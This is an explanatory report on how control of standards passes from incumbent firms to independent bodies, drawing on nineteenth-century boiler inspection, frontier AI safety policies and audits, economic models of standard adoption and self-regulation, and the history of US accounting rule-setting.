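# How standard-setting authority passes from incumbent firms to independent bodies

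## What standard-setting authority consists of

Standard-setting authority is the ability to decide what is acceptable in a product or a firm's conduct, and to have others act on that decision. A standard is a written rule or threshold, such as the pressure a boiler may carry or the safeguards an AI model needs before release. In many industries, the firms that had to meet a standard, or their trade association, at first wrote it and ran the tests, then lost some or all of that control to an outside body. This happened in accounting, interest-rate benchmarks and car safety. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, still hold most of the authority to set standards for their own products.

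### Steam boilers and the five powers

Eighteenth-century steam boilers rarely ran above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. The high-pressure boilers of the next century were more dangerous, and many of their operators had no training. Some put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives 104 recorded explosions and 209 deaths for the 1840s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths for the 1860s, though better recording and the spread of steam power explain part of the increase. No official inspected factory boilers. After a death, the coroner held an inquest, where jurors who knew little about engineering almost always ruled the death accidental.

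In January 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users in the Manchester area founded an association to inspect boilers, later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Its main purpose was safety, but Fairbairn also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". From 1859, insurance companies also sold inspection together with cover. German owners took a similar step after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the first TÜV, one of Germany's large inspection organisations, to an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded in response.

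What these bodies could and could not do shows that authority over a standard is really five powers.

- Writing the standard. Britain had no public rule on what made a boiler safe, so the association and the insurers applied their own.
- Running the evaluation, that is, the test or inspection that shows whether the thing meets the standard. Their inspectors did this, and the boilers they looked after had a good safety record.
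- Getting the evidence. A proper examination meant shutting the boiler down, and most owners disliked losing the output. One insurer told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that it then had to drop the policy or settle for a look at the outside.
- Publishing the result. The Manchester inspectors wrote two copies of each report, one for the files and one for the owner. Workers and neighbours got nothing.
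- Attaching consequences. The association only gave advice. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company said that his firm could do no more than refuse to renew a policy, and that he knew of defective boilers which went on working afterwards, sometimes with disastrous results.

The last of these gaps mattered most. One insurer estimated that fewer than 20,000 boilers were under inspection in 1870, less than a fifth of the total by the most generous count. Witnesses suspected that the owners who signed up were the careful ones.

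Parliament transferred only part of this authority to the state in the *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* (Irish Statute Book). An owner or user had to report a boiler explosion to the Board of Trade, a government department, within 24 hours or risk a fine of up to £20. Investigators could enter the premises, summon witnesses and demand documents, and the Board had to publish their reports. The notification form had a space for the name of the society that last inspected or insured the boiler. The state now collected and published evidence, but only about boilers that had already exploded, and inspection remained private and voluntary.

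The incumbents helped bring about that outcome. The Manchester association drafted the bill, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*, and its president sponsored it in the Commons. Bartrip found that over the rest of the decade, the trade unions' bills for compulsory inspection, insurance or certification failed largely because the private inspection bodies opposed them. Deaths from explosions had been falling since about 1870, so the Act should not be credited with ending the explosions. Better steel and construction may have caused the decline, and private inspection may have contributed.

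In the United States, the powers were divided among more bodies. An insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler, drew up standards in 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them a year later, according to a timeline from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then appointed a five-man board to write a boiler law. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its own code in 1915, and most US states and Canadian provinces later wrote it into their laws, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. In 1919 a group of chief inspectors founded the National Board, which one of them, Carl Myers of Ohio, described as the "enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee".

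In a state that adopted the code, several groups shared authority over the boiler standard. Engineers wrote it, legislators gave it legal force and inspectors applied it. One of these powers can pass to another group while the others stay where they are.

### Incumbents, independent bodies and the rest

An incumbent is the firm, group of firms or trade association that controls a standard or an evaluation before authority passes to another body. In this report, an independent body is an organisation that the firms it judges do not own or direct. The Manchester association was therefore an incumbent, because steam users paid for it and ran it, although historians call it an independent inspection body and its inspectors did not work for any single mill.

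Independence comes in degrees, and it can differ between powers such as drafting rules and enforcing them. ASME was a professional society that no boiler maker owned. But according to ASME, the man who proposed its code in 1911 was both its president and the head of a boiler company, and manufacturers helped write the rules alongside users and government agencies. The state inspectors who enforced the rules were more independent of the industry than the people who drafted them.

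A gatekeeper is a regulator, insurer, large buyer or court whose acceptance of a standard gives it force. The American states were strong gatekeepers for the ASME code. The British insurers were weak ones because owners could do without them. A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry funds to make and enforce rules for its own members, often supervised by a public agency. The Manchester association was not a self-regulatory organisation because it enforced nothing.

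Evaluations also differ by who does the testing. In a first-party evaluation, the firm tests its own product. In a second-party evaluation, the tester has a stake in the transaction and is typically the customer. In a third-party evaluation, the tester is independent of both sides. Boiler insurers don't fit neatly into any of these categories. According to the company, the founders of Hartford Steam Boiler thought insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and would guarantee its quality, because the insurer would pay for the losses if an inspection was bad. That works if the insured sum is large. In Britain, some owners took out policies for perhaps £100 just to get a cheap inspection, and the insurer sometimes skipped it because it had so little to lose.

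### Delegated and earned authority

The political scientist Jessica Green distinguishes two ways private bodies gain authority in *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014). Delegated authority comes from states, which hand a task to private actors and supervise them. Private bodies earn what Green calls entrepreneurial authority by writing rules and getting others to adopt them through persuasion, pressure or some material benefit.

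Green's examples in The Regulatory Review come from climate policy. Under the Clean Development Mechanism of the Kyoto Protocol, governments agreed to let private firms monitor carbon-offset projects, and a UN secretariat monitored the firms. Two non-governmental organisations created the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for companies to account for their emissions, while governments were still arguing over emissions trading. It became the usual standard without the backing of a treaty. Green expects governments to delegate authority where powerful states agree and a strong international organisation can supervise the private agents. Where the states disagree, or the organisation is weak or missing, she expects private bodies to set standards on their own initiative.

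She tested part of this on a random sample of 152 multilateral environmental agreements from 1902 to 2002, and found that states delegated throughout the century, but sparingly and with careful controls. Most earned authority arose in the two decades before the book. All her data are environmental, so her conditions may not hold elsewhere. She also found that earned authority does not seem to arise to solve coordination problems. The American boiler case looks like a partial exception, since Myers summed up the inspectors' aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp".

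The boiler code also shows that earned authority can become delegated authority. ASME had no mandate from the states when it began, and its code became binding because legislatures adopted it. A body can lose delegated authority if the state withdraws it, and earned authority if users switch to other standards.

### Frontier AI at the start of 2026

AI developers write their own safety rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. Many developers also signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to support outside testing, but these left most of the details to the companies. "They kind of write their own rules," Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said in an interview for *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026).

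Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how outside testing worked in practice. Most third-party assessors had only public information and public products to go on. Those who got further did so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely saw, and the developer could substantially influence the timing, the scope and what came out. Brundage and many of his co-authors want more auditing, and some work for organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in the diagnosis. Even so, the arrangements they describe match the companies' own documents fairly well. Power by power, the position was roughly this:

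| Power | What developers held | What outsiders held |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Each company wrote its own capability thresholds and safeguards | An EU code of practice set out how developers could comply with the AI Act; the US had no federal AI regulation |
| Running the evaluation | Companies ran most of the tests and chose which private testers to bring in | Government institutes in the UK and US tested some models before release |
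| Getting the evidence | Companies granted access contract by contract | The EU code called for free access for external evaluators of models that could pose systemic risks |
| Publishing the result | Companies issued the main safety reports and could influence what invited testers published | Anyone could publish tests of products on the open market |
| Attaching consequences | Companies decided whether to release a model | Buyers, insurers and investors could ask for audits, but nobody made the companies submit to them |

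The right-hand column does show some outside influence. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release, so an outside test could change a product even when the tester had no power to block it. Manchester's boiler inspectors were in much the same position. Two ideas that gained ground later in 2026 would affect different rows of the table. Assessors working inside the companies would get more of the evidence, and new standards bodies would take over writing some of the standards.

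Company rules can also influence legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes frameworks of this kind as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In Green's terms, the developers had begun to earn authority over other people's rules, so it is more important to know how firmly their own rules bound them.

### A rule that its author could change

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and safeguards for each. In it, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with one that does not contain that promise in its original form.

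In the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 entry still refers to a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 instead has one list of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and another of more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

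An appendix still contains a conditional obligation to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all relevant competitors can show strong safety measures and its own are worse. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen, and warns that it will often lack the information to be sure.

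The company's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. This argument is serious, but it was also available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise without the condition. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", and the blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. The new version is not weaker in every respect, because it also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, to get an outside review of it.

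Authority over a standard depends more on the procedure for changing it than on the motive for the change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, propose changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to help oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Regulators, customers and outside evaluators have no vote and no right to advance notice.

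A smaller case from 2024 shows the same thing. Anthropic had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its own policy, and the next version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic (2026) disclosed the lapse itself and argued that the short interval led to rushed testing, which may well be right. But a firm that misses a deadline set by another body has to persuade that body to change it. Extending the boiler law in 1890 took another Act of Parliament, and the Manchester association could lobby over the wording but could not amend it alone.

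Anthropic's policy has gone through four more versions since February, the latest dated 8 July 2026. The April revisions confirmed that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This gives management less control over one decision, but Anthropic made the change by amending its own policy and could presumably reverse it the same way. In the February text, Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

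## Models of when control of a standard changes hands

An incumbent can favour outside judges in principle and still keep the decision for itself, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 policy. Economists and political scientists have proposed several explanations for why incumbents give up control. Most of these fall under four models, which deal with users who want to share a standard, an industry body that polices its own members, firms that choose their own certifier, and the politics that follow a crisis.

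### Users who want to share a standard

A standard is often more useful when others use it too. A boiler maker selling in ten states would rather build to one code than to ten. Economists call this a network effect, and Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* how it can keep out a better standard. If users move to the new standard gradually, the early ones suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so each has a reason to wait. They call the result "excess inertia". Their 1985 paper had found that identical firms with complete information avoid this problem, but that firms unsure how much the others want to change can stay with the old standard even when all of them would gain by moving.

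A simple rule, which boils these models down a long way, shows when the waiting ends. Suppose all users are alike and a share s of them has already moved to the new standard. Each user gets a benefit b multiplied by the share of users on the same standard. The new standard is better by an amount d, whoever else uses it, and switching costs c. Then:

- a user who stays gets b(1 − s);
- a user who switches gets d + bs − c.

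Switching pays if d + bs − c > b(1 − s), which rearranges to

s > 1/2 − (d − c)/(2b).

The right-hand side is the tipping threshold. If the new standard's advantage equals the switching cost, the threshold is one half and users follow the majority. A bigger advantage lowers the threshold, though by less if sharing a standard is very valuable. If d is greater than b + c, a user will switch even when nobody else has.

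As an illustration, let b = 5 and c = 1. If d = 2, the threshold is 40%. Nobody switches below that share, although each user gets 5 now and would get 6 if they all switched together. If a scandal damages the old standard and raises d to 5, the threshold falls to 10%. The scandal alone moves nobody, because the first user to leave would give up 5 to get 4. But if a large buyer or a regulator can move 15% of users at once, a user who switches gets 4.75 and a user who stays gets 4.25, so everyone else follows. Before the scandal, the same move would have left those 15% with 1.75 each, and nobody else would have followed.

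The incumbent has moves of its own, and the rule shows how much they are worth:

| Situation | d | c | Threshold | Does a gatekeeper with 15% tip the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 2 | 1 | 40% | No |
| After the scandal | 5 | 1 | 10% | Yes |
| The incumbent then improves its own standard | 3 | 1 | 30% | No |
| The incumbent instead makes leaving more expensive | 5 | 3 | 30% | No |

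In the last two rows, the incumbent keeps its users without having to match the new standard. It only needs to bring the threshold back above the gatekeeper's share before the gatekeeper acts. Farrell and Saloner similarly found that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently. For a standards body, the equivalent might be a fee waiver or a quick partial reform.

Farrell and Saloner also found that users can move to a new standard too readily, because those who move don't count the loss to the users left "stranded" on the old one. So even if users abandoned an incumbent's standard, that doesn't prove the change was worth making.

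The rule is weak because it assumes that users look only at how many others have moved so far. If they know each other's preferences and think ahead, they may all switch before anyone reaches the threshold, as in the 1985 result. But Farrell and Klemperer, in a 2007 survey of research on switching costs and network effects, describe how expectations tend to favour established firms and make late entry hard.

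Real users also differ. Suppose a fifth of them have a switching cost of 9 instead of 1, so their threshold after the scandal is 90%. The gatekeeper gets the other four-fifths to switch, but the share stops at 80%, below the remaining users' threshold, and the old standard keeps a fifth of the market.

Two standards can also coexist because users may not have to choose between them. If a regulator accepts certificates under both, users on different standards still get a fraction k of the benefit of sharing one, and the threshold becomes 1/2 − (d − c)/(2b(1 − k)). With the pre-scandal numbers and k = 0.8, it drops from 40% to zero, and users can choose almost entirely on merit. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) modelled firms that decide whether to make their products compatible. If network effects are not too strong and the firms start with similar numbers of users, they choose compatibility.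 A firm that gains a large lead in users may end compatibility, but the smaller one then cuts its prices to catch up, and no firm ends up dominant.

Forecasts that a market will tip to a single product deserve some suspicion. The European Commission predicted that Microsoft's Media Player would dominate its market. Spulber (2008), who thinks the Commission's arguments were badly flawed, notes that this did not happen.

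The rule doesn't account for who controls the new standard, which is its biggest limit for the question of authority. Users could tip from one incumbent's standard to another's without an independent body gaining control. Because d is the advantage as users perceive it, whoever publishes comparisons of the two standards can change it.

### An industry body that polices its own members

In the coordination model, the incumbent loses users to another party's standard. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, studied an incumbent that keeps its position and asked how strictly it will police its own members. Their examples are the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers, to which the US government had delegated part of its regulation of financial markets.

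In the model, a client hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment. The outcome is either high or low, and the client cannot see which. The agent can therefore report a low outcome when it was high and keep the difference. A self-regulatory organisation can investigate to find the true outcome, but each investigation costs money. It decides in advance how often to investigate and what penalty to impose, aiming to make its members, the agents, as well off as possible.

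*Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) describes two ways for clients to keep an agent honest, which it calls the whip and the carrot. The whip is a penalty for lying, which costs the client less but only works if somebody investigates often enough. The carrot is a success fee, which gives the agent a share of the money for reporting a high outcome. When the industry body rarely investigates, clients have to rely on a large success fee.

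Competition between agents does not bring the fee down, because clients know that an agent who offered to work for less would have a reason to cheat. The members therefore earn more than they would under strict enforcement, even though nobody fixes a price. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that control over enforcement gives market power to a group of otherwise competitive firms.

Van Koten and Ortmann calculate the fee needed to keep an agent honest for a laboratory experiment. In their baseline version, an investment yields 200 with a probability of 25% and 20 otherwise. Under their assumptions about how agents view risk, the fee is 180 if the industry body never investigates, about 83 if it checks 32% of the low outcomes that agents report, and about 20 if it checks 67%.

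The body chooses 32%, which gives its members the best combination of high fees and many clients. At zero, clients with other uses for their money would stay away. A government that cared only about clients, and had to do all the investigating itself, would choose 67%.

Now let the government watch what the industry body does and then decide whether to add investigations of its own. These cost more, 40 each against 10, because the government knows less about the business, and the clients pay for them. The payoffs are in the experiment's own units:

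| Share of low reports the industry body checks | Members' payoff with no government | Government's best reply | Members' payoff after the reply | Clients' payoff after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Check 67% | 8 | 6 |
| 32% | 17 | Check a further 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | 11 | Do nothing | 11 | 13 |

If the government cannot respond, the industry body picks the middle row and its members get 17. Once it can, the body's best choice is the bottom row, where the body investigates exactly as often as the government would have, and the government stays out. Clients are better off than if the government had investigated, because the body's investigations are cheaper.

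A government that never investigates anyone may still be the reason the industry investigates, so counting public enforcement actions would not measure its influence. The transfer of authority is also very limited. The evaluation becomes stricter, but the incumbent still runs it, and the rule against fraud stays the same.

Van Koten and Ortmann had people play the industry body and the government, and found that they behaved largely as the theory predicts. The players saw payoff tables like this one, so the experiment is decent evidence that people follow these incentives once they understand them. It can't show that real agencies face the same incentives, because Van Koten and Ortmann chose plausible values and did not calibrate them to any actual market. Even within their design, the industry body does not always do all the checking. In two of the eight versions, they mark an equilibrium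 in which both sides investigate at the lower rate. In one of these, the members get 31 in that equilibrium and would get only 15 if their own body did all the checking.

The threat also has to be believable. The government must want more enforcement than the industry does and be able to pay for it. If the government's cost per investigation rises from 40 to 55, the rate it would choose alone falls from 67% to 54%, and the industry body can keep it out with less enforcement. If the government will not act at all, the industry body returns to a rate of 32%. The Manchester boiler association fits the model, though it is only one case. The threat of government inspection it faced was probably never strong, and most boilers went without inspection.

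DeMarzo and colleagues also assume a single industry body. *Competition among Exchanges and Enforcement Policy* instead models two for-profit exchanges that police their own brokers and compete for trading volume. If investors cannot tell how well each exchange monitors its brokers, competition produces a race to the bottom, and total welfare is lower than under a monopoly. Splitting up an incumbent's authority therefore does not by itself protect customers.

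Self-regulation may also leave clients worse off, because investigations by an industry body can crowd out reputational penalties. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, a later model by DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), clients can punish bad results by taking their business elsewhere. This costs little, but it can penalize an honest agent who had bad luck. Finally, an industry may not need a body to respond to a threat. Suijs (2019) examined whether firms can hold off disclosure rules by voluntarily disclosing more, and pointed to corporate social responsibility reports as an area where regulators had mostly stayed away.

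### Firms that choose their own certifier

Firms can often choose the body that polices them, a possibility the models so far have left out. In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) study the sponsor of a product or standard who has to persuade sceptical users and can choose who vouches for it. The sponsor might be a company with a new technology or an author with a manuscript.

In Lerner and Tirole's model, the sponsor picks a certifier, the certifier then studies the product and gives its verdict, and finally users decide whether to adopt the product. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the sponsor and how much they care about quality for users. A certifier more sympathetic to the sponsor is more likely to approve the product, but its approval is less convincing to users.

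A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the sponsoring firm chooses a certifier. A product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A certifier approves the product if its quality is at least t, so a stricter certifier has a higher t. The average quality of approved products is then (t + 10)/2. Users add their existing trust in the firm, r, to this average and buy if the total is at least 8. The firm wants the lowest t at which users will still buy.

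| Trust in the firm (r) | Average quality users need to expect | Most lenient certifier that works (t) | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 60% |
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 40% |

In the model, the most trusted firm goes to a certifier that approves everything, while a firm that nobody trusts has to accept a strict certifier and will probably fail. The distrusted firm accepts this because it has no other way to convince people. This result reverses the common intuition that good firms seek out strict certifiers to prove their quality.

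The firm can also offer users a concession, such as a cheaper licence. If the untrusted firm offers a concession worth 2 to users, they only need to expect an average quality of 6. The firm can then use a certifier with t = 2, which doubles its chance of approval to 80%. Concessions and strictness are substitutes, so a firm that cannot find a strict enough certifier has to make larger concessions. This matches a result in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, the 2004 working paper behind the article, where a limited range of certifiers forces the sponsor to concede more than it would like.

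In the same paper, a sponsor that can have its preferred certifier loses nothing by letting that certifier design the standard. A firm can therefore let an outside body write a standard and give up very little, because it chose the body. Judging such a transfer requires knowing who selected the new author and whether the firm could have gone elsewhere.

Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulating these choices cannot improve on what private parties choose when users find a standard only mildly attractive, probably because those users are already demanding enough. For attractive standards, partial regulation reduces welfare, perhaps because a sponsor that has to accept a stricter certifier will make fewer concessions.

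Lerner and Tirole later tested the theory with Chiao in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, which compared the procedures of standard-setting organisations. They found, as the model predicts, that organisations more oriented to sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them, and that better standards tended to go to these organisations. The link between concessions and friendliness to users was weaker where a sponsor had only a few organisations to choose from. These are correlations, and sponsor-friendly organisations may attract better standards for other reasons, but that pattern is hard to explain if strong sponsors look for strict organisations.

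The model works only if users know how strict each certifier is. Suppose they believe that every certifier has t = 4 when one has t = 0. A firm with r = 1 will go to the lenient one, always get approval and sell as if it had passed a real test, so users no longer provide any discipline.

It also depends on the users being the people who get hurt. The British mill owners who took out token boiler insurance were the insurer's customers and may have been content with what they got. The workers and neighbours near the boiler had no say in who inspected it. Where most of the harm falls on outsiders, even a well-informed customer may still prefer the friendly certifier, so the case for letting a gatekeeper choose is much stronger.

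### Why a crisis is not enough

*The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009), edited by Mattli and Woods, examines what has to happen between a scandal and a new rule, whereas economists tend to treat the scandal as a change in a model's parameters. Mattli and Woods ask when regulation serves broad interests and when a small group of powerful firms captures it. They argue that this depends on the forum where people make the rules and on the demand for change.

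A forum can be open, with access for outsiders and some control by citizens, or it can be like a club. Bazin's (2010) review of *The Politics of Global Regulation* describes the clubs as exclusive, closed and secretive. On the demand side, people first need information about the harm. That information has to reach groups whose interests are affected, and those groups need shared ideas about what to do instead. They also need the money and expertise to stay involved, since making rules takes a long time.

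Together, the two parts give four combinations:

| | Club-like forum | Open forum |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow or disorganised demand | Incumbents write the rules in private | Incumbents write the rules in public, because few others take part |
| Broad and organised demand | Outsiders win some concessions at best | Outsiders have a real chance of a rule that serves them |

The top right-hand box is the least obvious. CESRAN's *Book Review* explains that without broad demand for change, even a formally open forum becomes inaccessible. Anyone may comment on a 200-page draft standard, but most of those who do have employers who pay them to read it. Opening up the committee may change very little if the reform does nothing about who can afford to sit on it.

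A chapter by Abbott and Snidal, which divides regulation into five stages (agenda-setting, negotiation, implementation, monitoring and enforcement), helps to explain why a crisis is not enough to transfer control of a standard. A disaster puts an issue on the agenda but has much less effect on the later stages, which can last for years after the public has lost interest. The firms stay involved throughout because the rule affects their business every day, while each customer or neighbour has only a small stake in it. Unless somebody pays for engineers and lawyers to represent the other side, only the firms will still be taking part when the details are discussed.

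The boiler laws fit this account fairly well. In Britain, the Manchester association had the engineers and the draft bill, and inspection remained private. Massachusetts passed a binding law after the Brockton explosion, but by then the industry had been using written standards for more than 15 years, so the state's new board could build on those standards.

The framework has a harder time explaining what followed in Britain, where the trade unions organised, proposed bills for compulsory inspection in an open parliament, and lost. The unions may have had too little money, or Parliament may have been less open to them than it looked. But if researchers use the outcome to decide whether the demand was broad enough and the forum open enough, the framework will fit any result and so can't predict one. To test it, they would have to assess both conditions before the decision, for example by counting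 the groups outside the industry that had paid technical staff working on the issue.

The framework also has no threshold or formula. Bazin argues that Mattli and Woods do not properly develop the concept of an institution, even though their book is about how institutions shape rules. He also thinks they rely too heavily on a market view of politics. The book covers global regulation, where forums are usually more remote than a national parliament, so their pessimism about capture may not apply to domestic rules.

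Its cases do show that exclusion from an official forum does not always stop campaigners. Vogel's chapter covers "civil regulation", which develops on topics that states have failed to regulate. Some excluded campaigners build their own forum, as environmental groups did with forest certification. In Green's terms, the new body then has to earn its authority from scratch.

### What each model predicts about incumbents

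All four models are consistent with an incumbent tightening its own rules after a scandal, but they differ on which incumbents will do this, for how long, and who will end up controlling the standard.

| Model | What incumbents should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Rush to close the gap in quality or make leaving costly before a large gatekeeper moves. If they fail, they lose most users quickly | Users drift away one at a time over many years, with no gatekeeper involved |
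| Self-regulation | Enforce just strictly enough to keep the government out, remain in control, and relax when the threat fades | An industry body ignores a credible threat, or stays strict long after the threat has gone |
| Forum shopping | Trusted firms pick friendly certifiers. Distrusted firms accept strict ones or offer concessions | The most trusted firms volunteer for the strictest judge while easier ones are available and acceptable to users |
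| Mattli and Woods | Give way in public while attention is high, then win back ground in the details unless organised opponents stay involved | A crisis produces a lasting transfer with no organised group outside the industry behind it |

Timing is the best way to tell the coordination and self-regulation models apart. If the incumbent becomes less willing to give up control when a bill fails in parliament, it was responding to the threat of regulation, which fits the self-regulation model. If this happens once its biggest buyer has renewed its contract, the incumbent was worried about losing users, which fits the coordination model. A change that lasts through both events needs another explanation, such as a law that the incumbent cannot amend or an opponent with a permanent staff.

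Of the four models, only the forum-shopping model distinguishes between firms within an industry. The others treat the incumbents as a bloc, so they can't explain why one company welcomes an outside evaluator and its closest competitor refuses. Under the forum-shopping model, when a firm volunteers for evaluation, its choice of certifier is evidence of how much persuading its customers need, but tells us little about how safe the product is.

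More than one model can apply to the same case. In accounting, the public authority could both threaten to write the rules itself and decide whose rules listed companies had to follow, so it was the threat in the self-regulation model and the gatekeeper in the coordination model.

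## Transfer by public authority: accounting rules, audit oversight and LIBOR

Since 1934, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had the legal power to decide how listed companies calculate their profits, but it has mostly left that job to private bodies. In 1973 the new Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) took over from the accounting profession's own committee, although no law required the change. Governments acted more directly in two later cases. Congress took oversight of company audits away from the profession in 2002, and the British government removed the LIBOR interest rate from the control of the banks' trade association after a scandal in 2012.

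### Rules that the profession wrote

In the 1920s George O. May, senior partner of the audit firm Price, Waterhouse & Co., feared that the government would take over accounting. *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* (Zeff, 2021) describes how May tried to prevent this by offering the profession's help to the New York Stock Exchange. In 1932 he and the senior partners of five other large audit firms proposed broad principles for listed companies. They also proposed that auditors certify that accounts followed "accepted principles of accounting". May did not want every company to use the same methods. He thought investors mainly needed to know which method a company used and that the company would stick to it.

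The exchange approved the new certificate in January 1934, a few months before Congress created the SEC, but someone still had to decide which principles were accepted. In 1939 the profession's national body, now the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), gave this job to its Committee on Accounting Procedure. The committee acted under pressure from the SEC's chief accountant, according to the chronology *Evolution of US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) 1929-2004*. It issued 51 bulletins in 20 years but did not choose firmly between methods already in use. A method counted as accepted if enough companies used it, even when the committee recommended another.

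Critics, many of them accountants, complained that investors could not compare one company's accounts with another's. In 1959 the AICPA replaced the committee with the Accounting Principles Board. According to the AICPA's *Establishing Financial Accounting Standards* (1972), all 18 Board members at that time belonged to the institute, and 14 were in public practice. By tradition, each of the eight largest audit firms had a seat. Members served without pay and kept their jobs, though most spent half to two-thirds of their time on Board work.

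The Board wrote the standards, and audit firms evaluated companies by examining their records. Companies published their accounts with the auditor's opinion attached. The SEC had the most power to impose consequences because it could object to the accounts a company filed. The profession could discipline a member who failed to point out a departure from accepted principles, but a principle could count as accepted without the Board's approval.

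### The investment credit dispute

In 1962 Congress let companies subtract a percentage of the cost of new machinery from their income tax, because the Kennedy administration wanted them to invest more. Accountants disagreed about when this saving should appear in profits. Suppose a company buys a machine for $1 million, gets a 7% tax credit and expects the machine to last ten years. Under the flow-through method, it adds the whole $70,000 to its profit in the first year. Under the deferral method, it treats the credit as a discount on the machine, so its profit is $7,000 higher in each of the ten years. The company receives the same cash either way, but its first-year profit is $63,000 higher under flow-through.

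The Board chose deferral in December 1962. The SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco* describes what followed. Four of the Board members from the eight largest audit firms had dissented, and three of them said their firms would not follow the opinion. Government and industry objected that companies would invest less if they could not show the benefit at once. In January 1963 the SEC said it would accept either method, and in March 1964 the Board accepted flow-through as well. Board member Leonard Spacek complained in a dissent that neither the Board nor the SEC had shown any concern for the investor.

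The Board formally kept its authority to write standards, but the SEC would accept accounts from a company that ignored this one. Without the SEC's support, the Board could not even keep the large audit firms united. Those firms had clients who stood to report higher profits under flow-through. The dissenters may also have preferred it on technical grounds, so their votes are not proof that clients influenced them.

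The profession was reluctant to make the Board's opinions more binding. In 1964 the AICPA's governing Council rejected a proposal to treat them as the only accepted principles on the subjects they covered. It instead told members to ensure that companies disclosed any material departure from the opinions. Council later approved an ethics rule to back this up, but the rule narrowly missed the two-thirds majority required in a postal ballot of members.

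The AICPA study stated in 1972 that the SEC had not "overtly" overruled the Board since 1963, but *SEC preempts the Accounting Principles Board in 1965* (Zeff, 2007) examines a later intervention, over how companies should classify deferred tax on instalment sales. Charles Horngren, who served on the Board, compared the SEC to top management and the Board to lower management that did an enormous amount of unpaid work. He thought people were wrong to call the Board timid, because it had no assurance that the SEC would support it. Leonard Savoie, another AICPA official, pointed out that the arrangement let the SEC keep a small accounting staff while the private body took most of the criticism.

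When Congress brought back the investment credit in 1967 and 1971, the Board tried again to set how companies accounted for it, and failed both times. Congress settled the question in 1971 with a law that no company had to use any particular method for the credit in accounts subject to federal regulation.

### The Wheat study

In January 1971, after several years of complaints about company accounts, the AICPA brought together 35 accountants from 21 firms to discuss its role in setting standards. It then asked a seven-man group, chaired by the lawyer and former SEC commissioner Francis Wheat, how to get "better results faster". Besides Wheat, the group included three partners in audit firms, an investment banker, a General Motors vice-president and an accounting professor. It held a public hearing, met the SEC twice and reported unanimously in March 1972.

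Its evidence on delay was strong. The AICPA had authorised 24 research studies for the Board, but only 11 had led to publications by the end of 1971. The opinion on accounting for mergers came out almost 11 years after the institute authorised the research. Some projects waited more than two years just for an author.

The group found it hard to assess the risk that clients would press members to vote a certain way, and thought that pressure from a member's own partners might be a greater danger. It concluded that the appearance of dependence was perhaps a bigger problem than actual dependence. The case for an independent board therefore rested more on public confidence than on proof that clients had distorted the rules.
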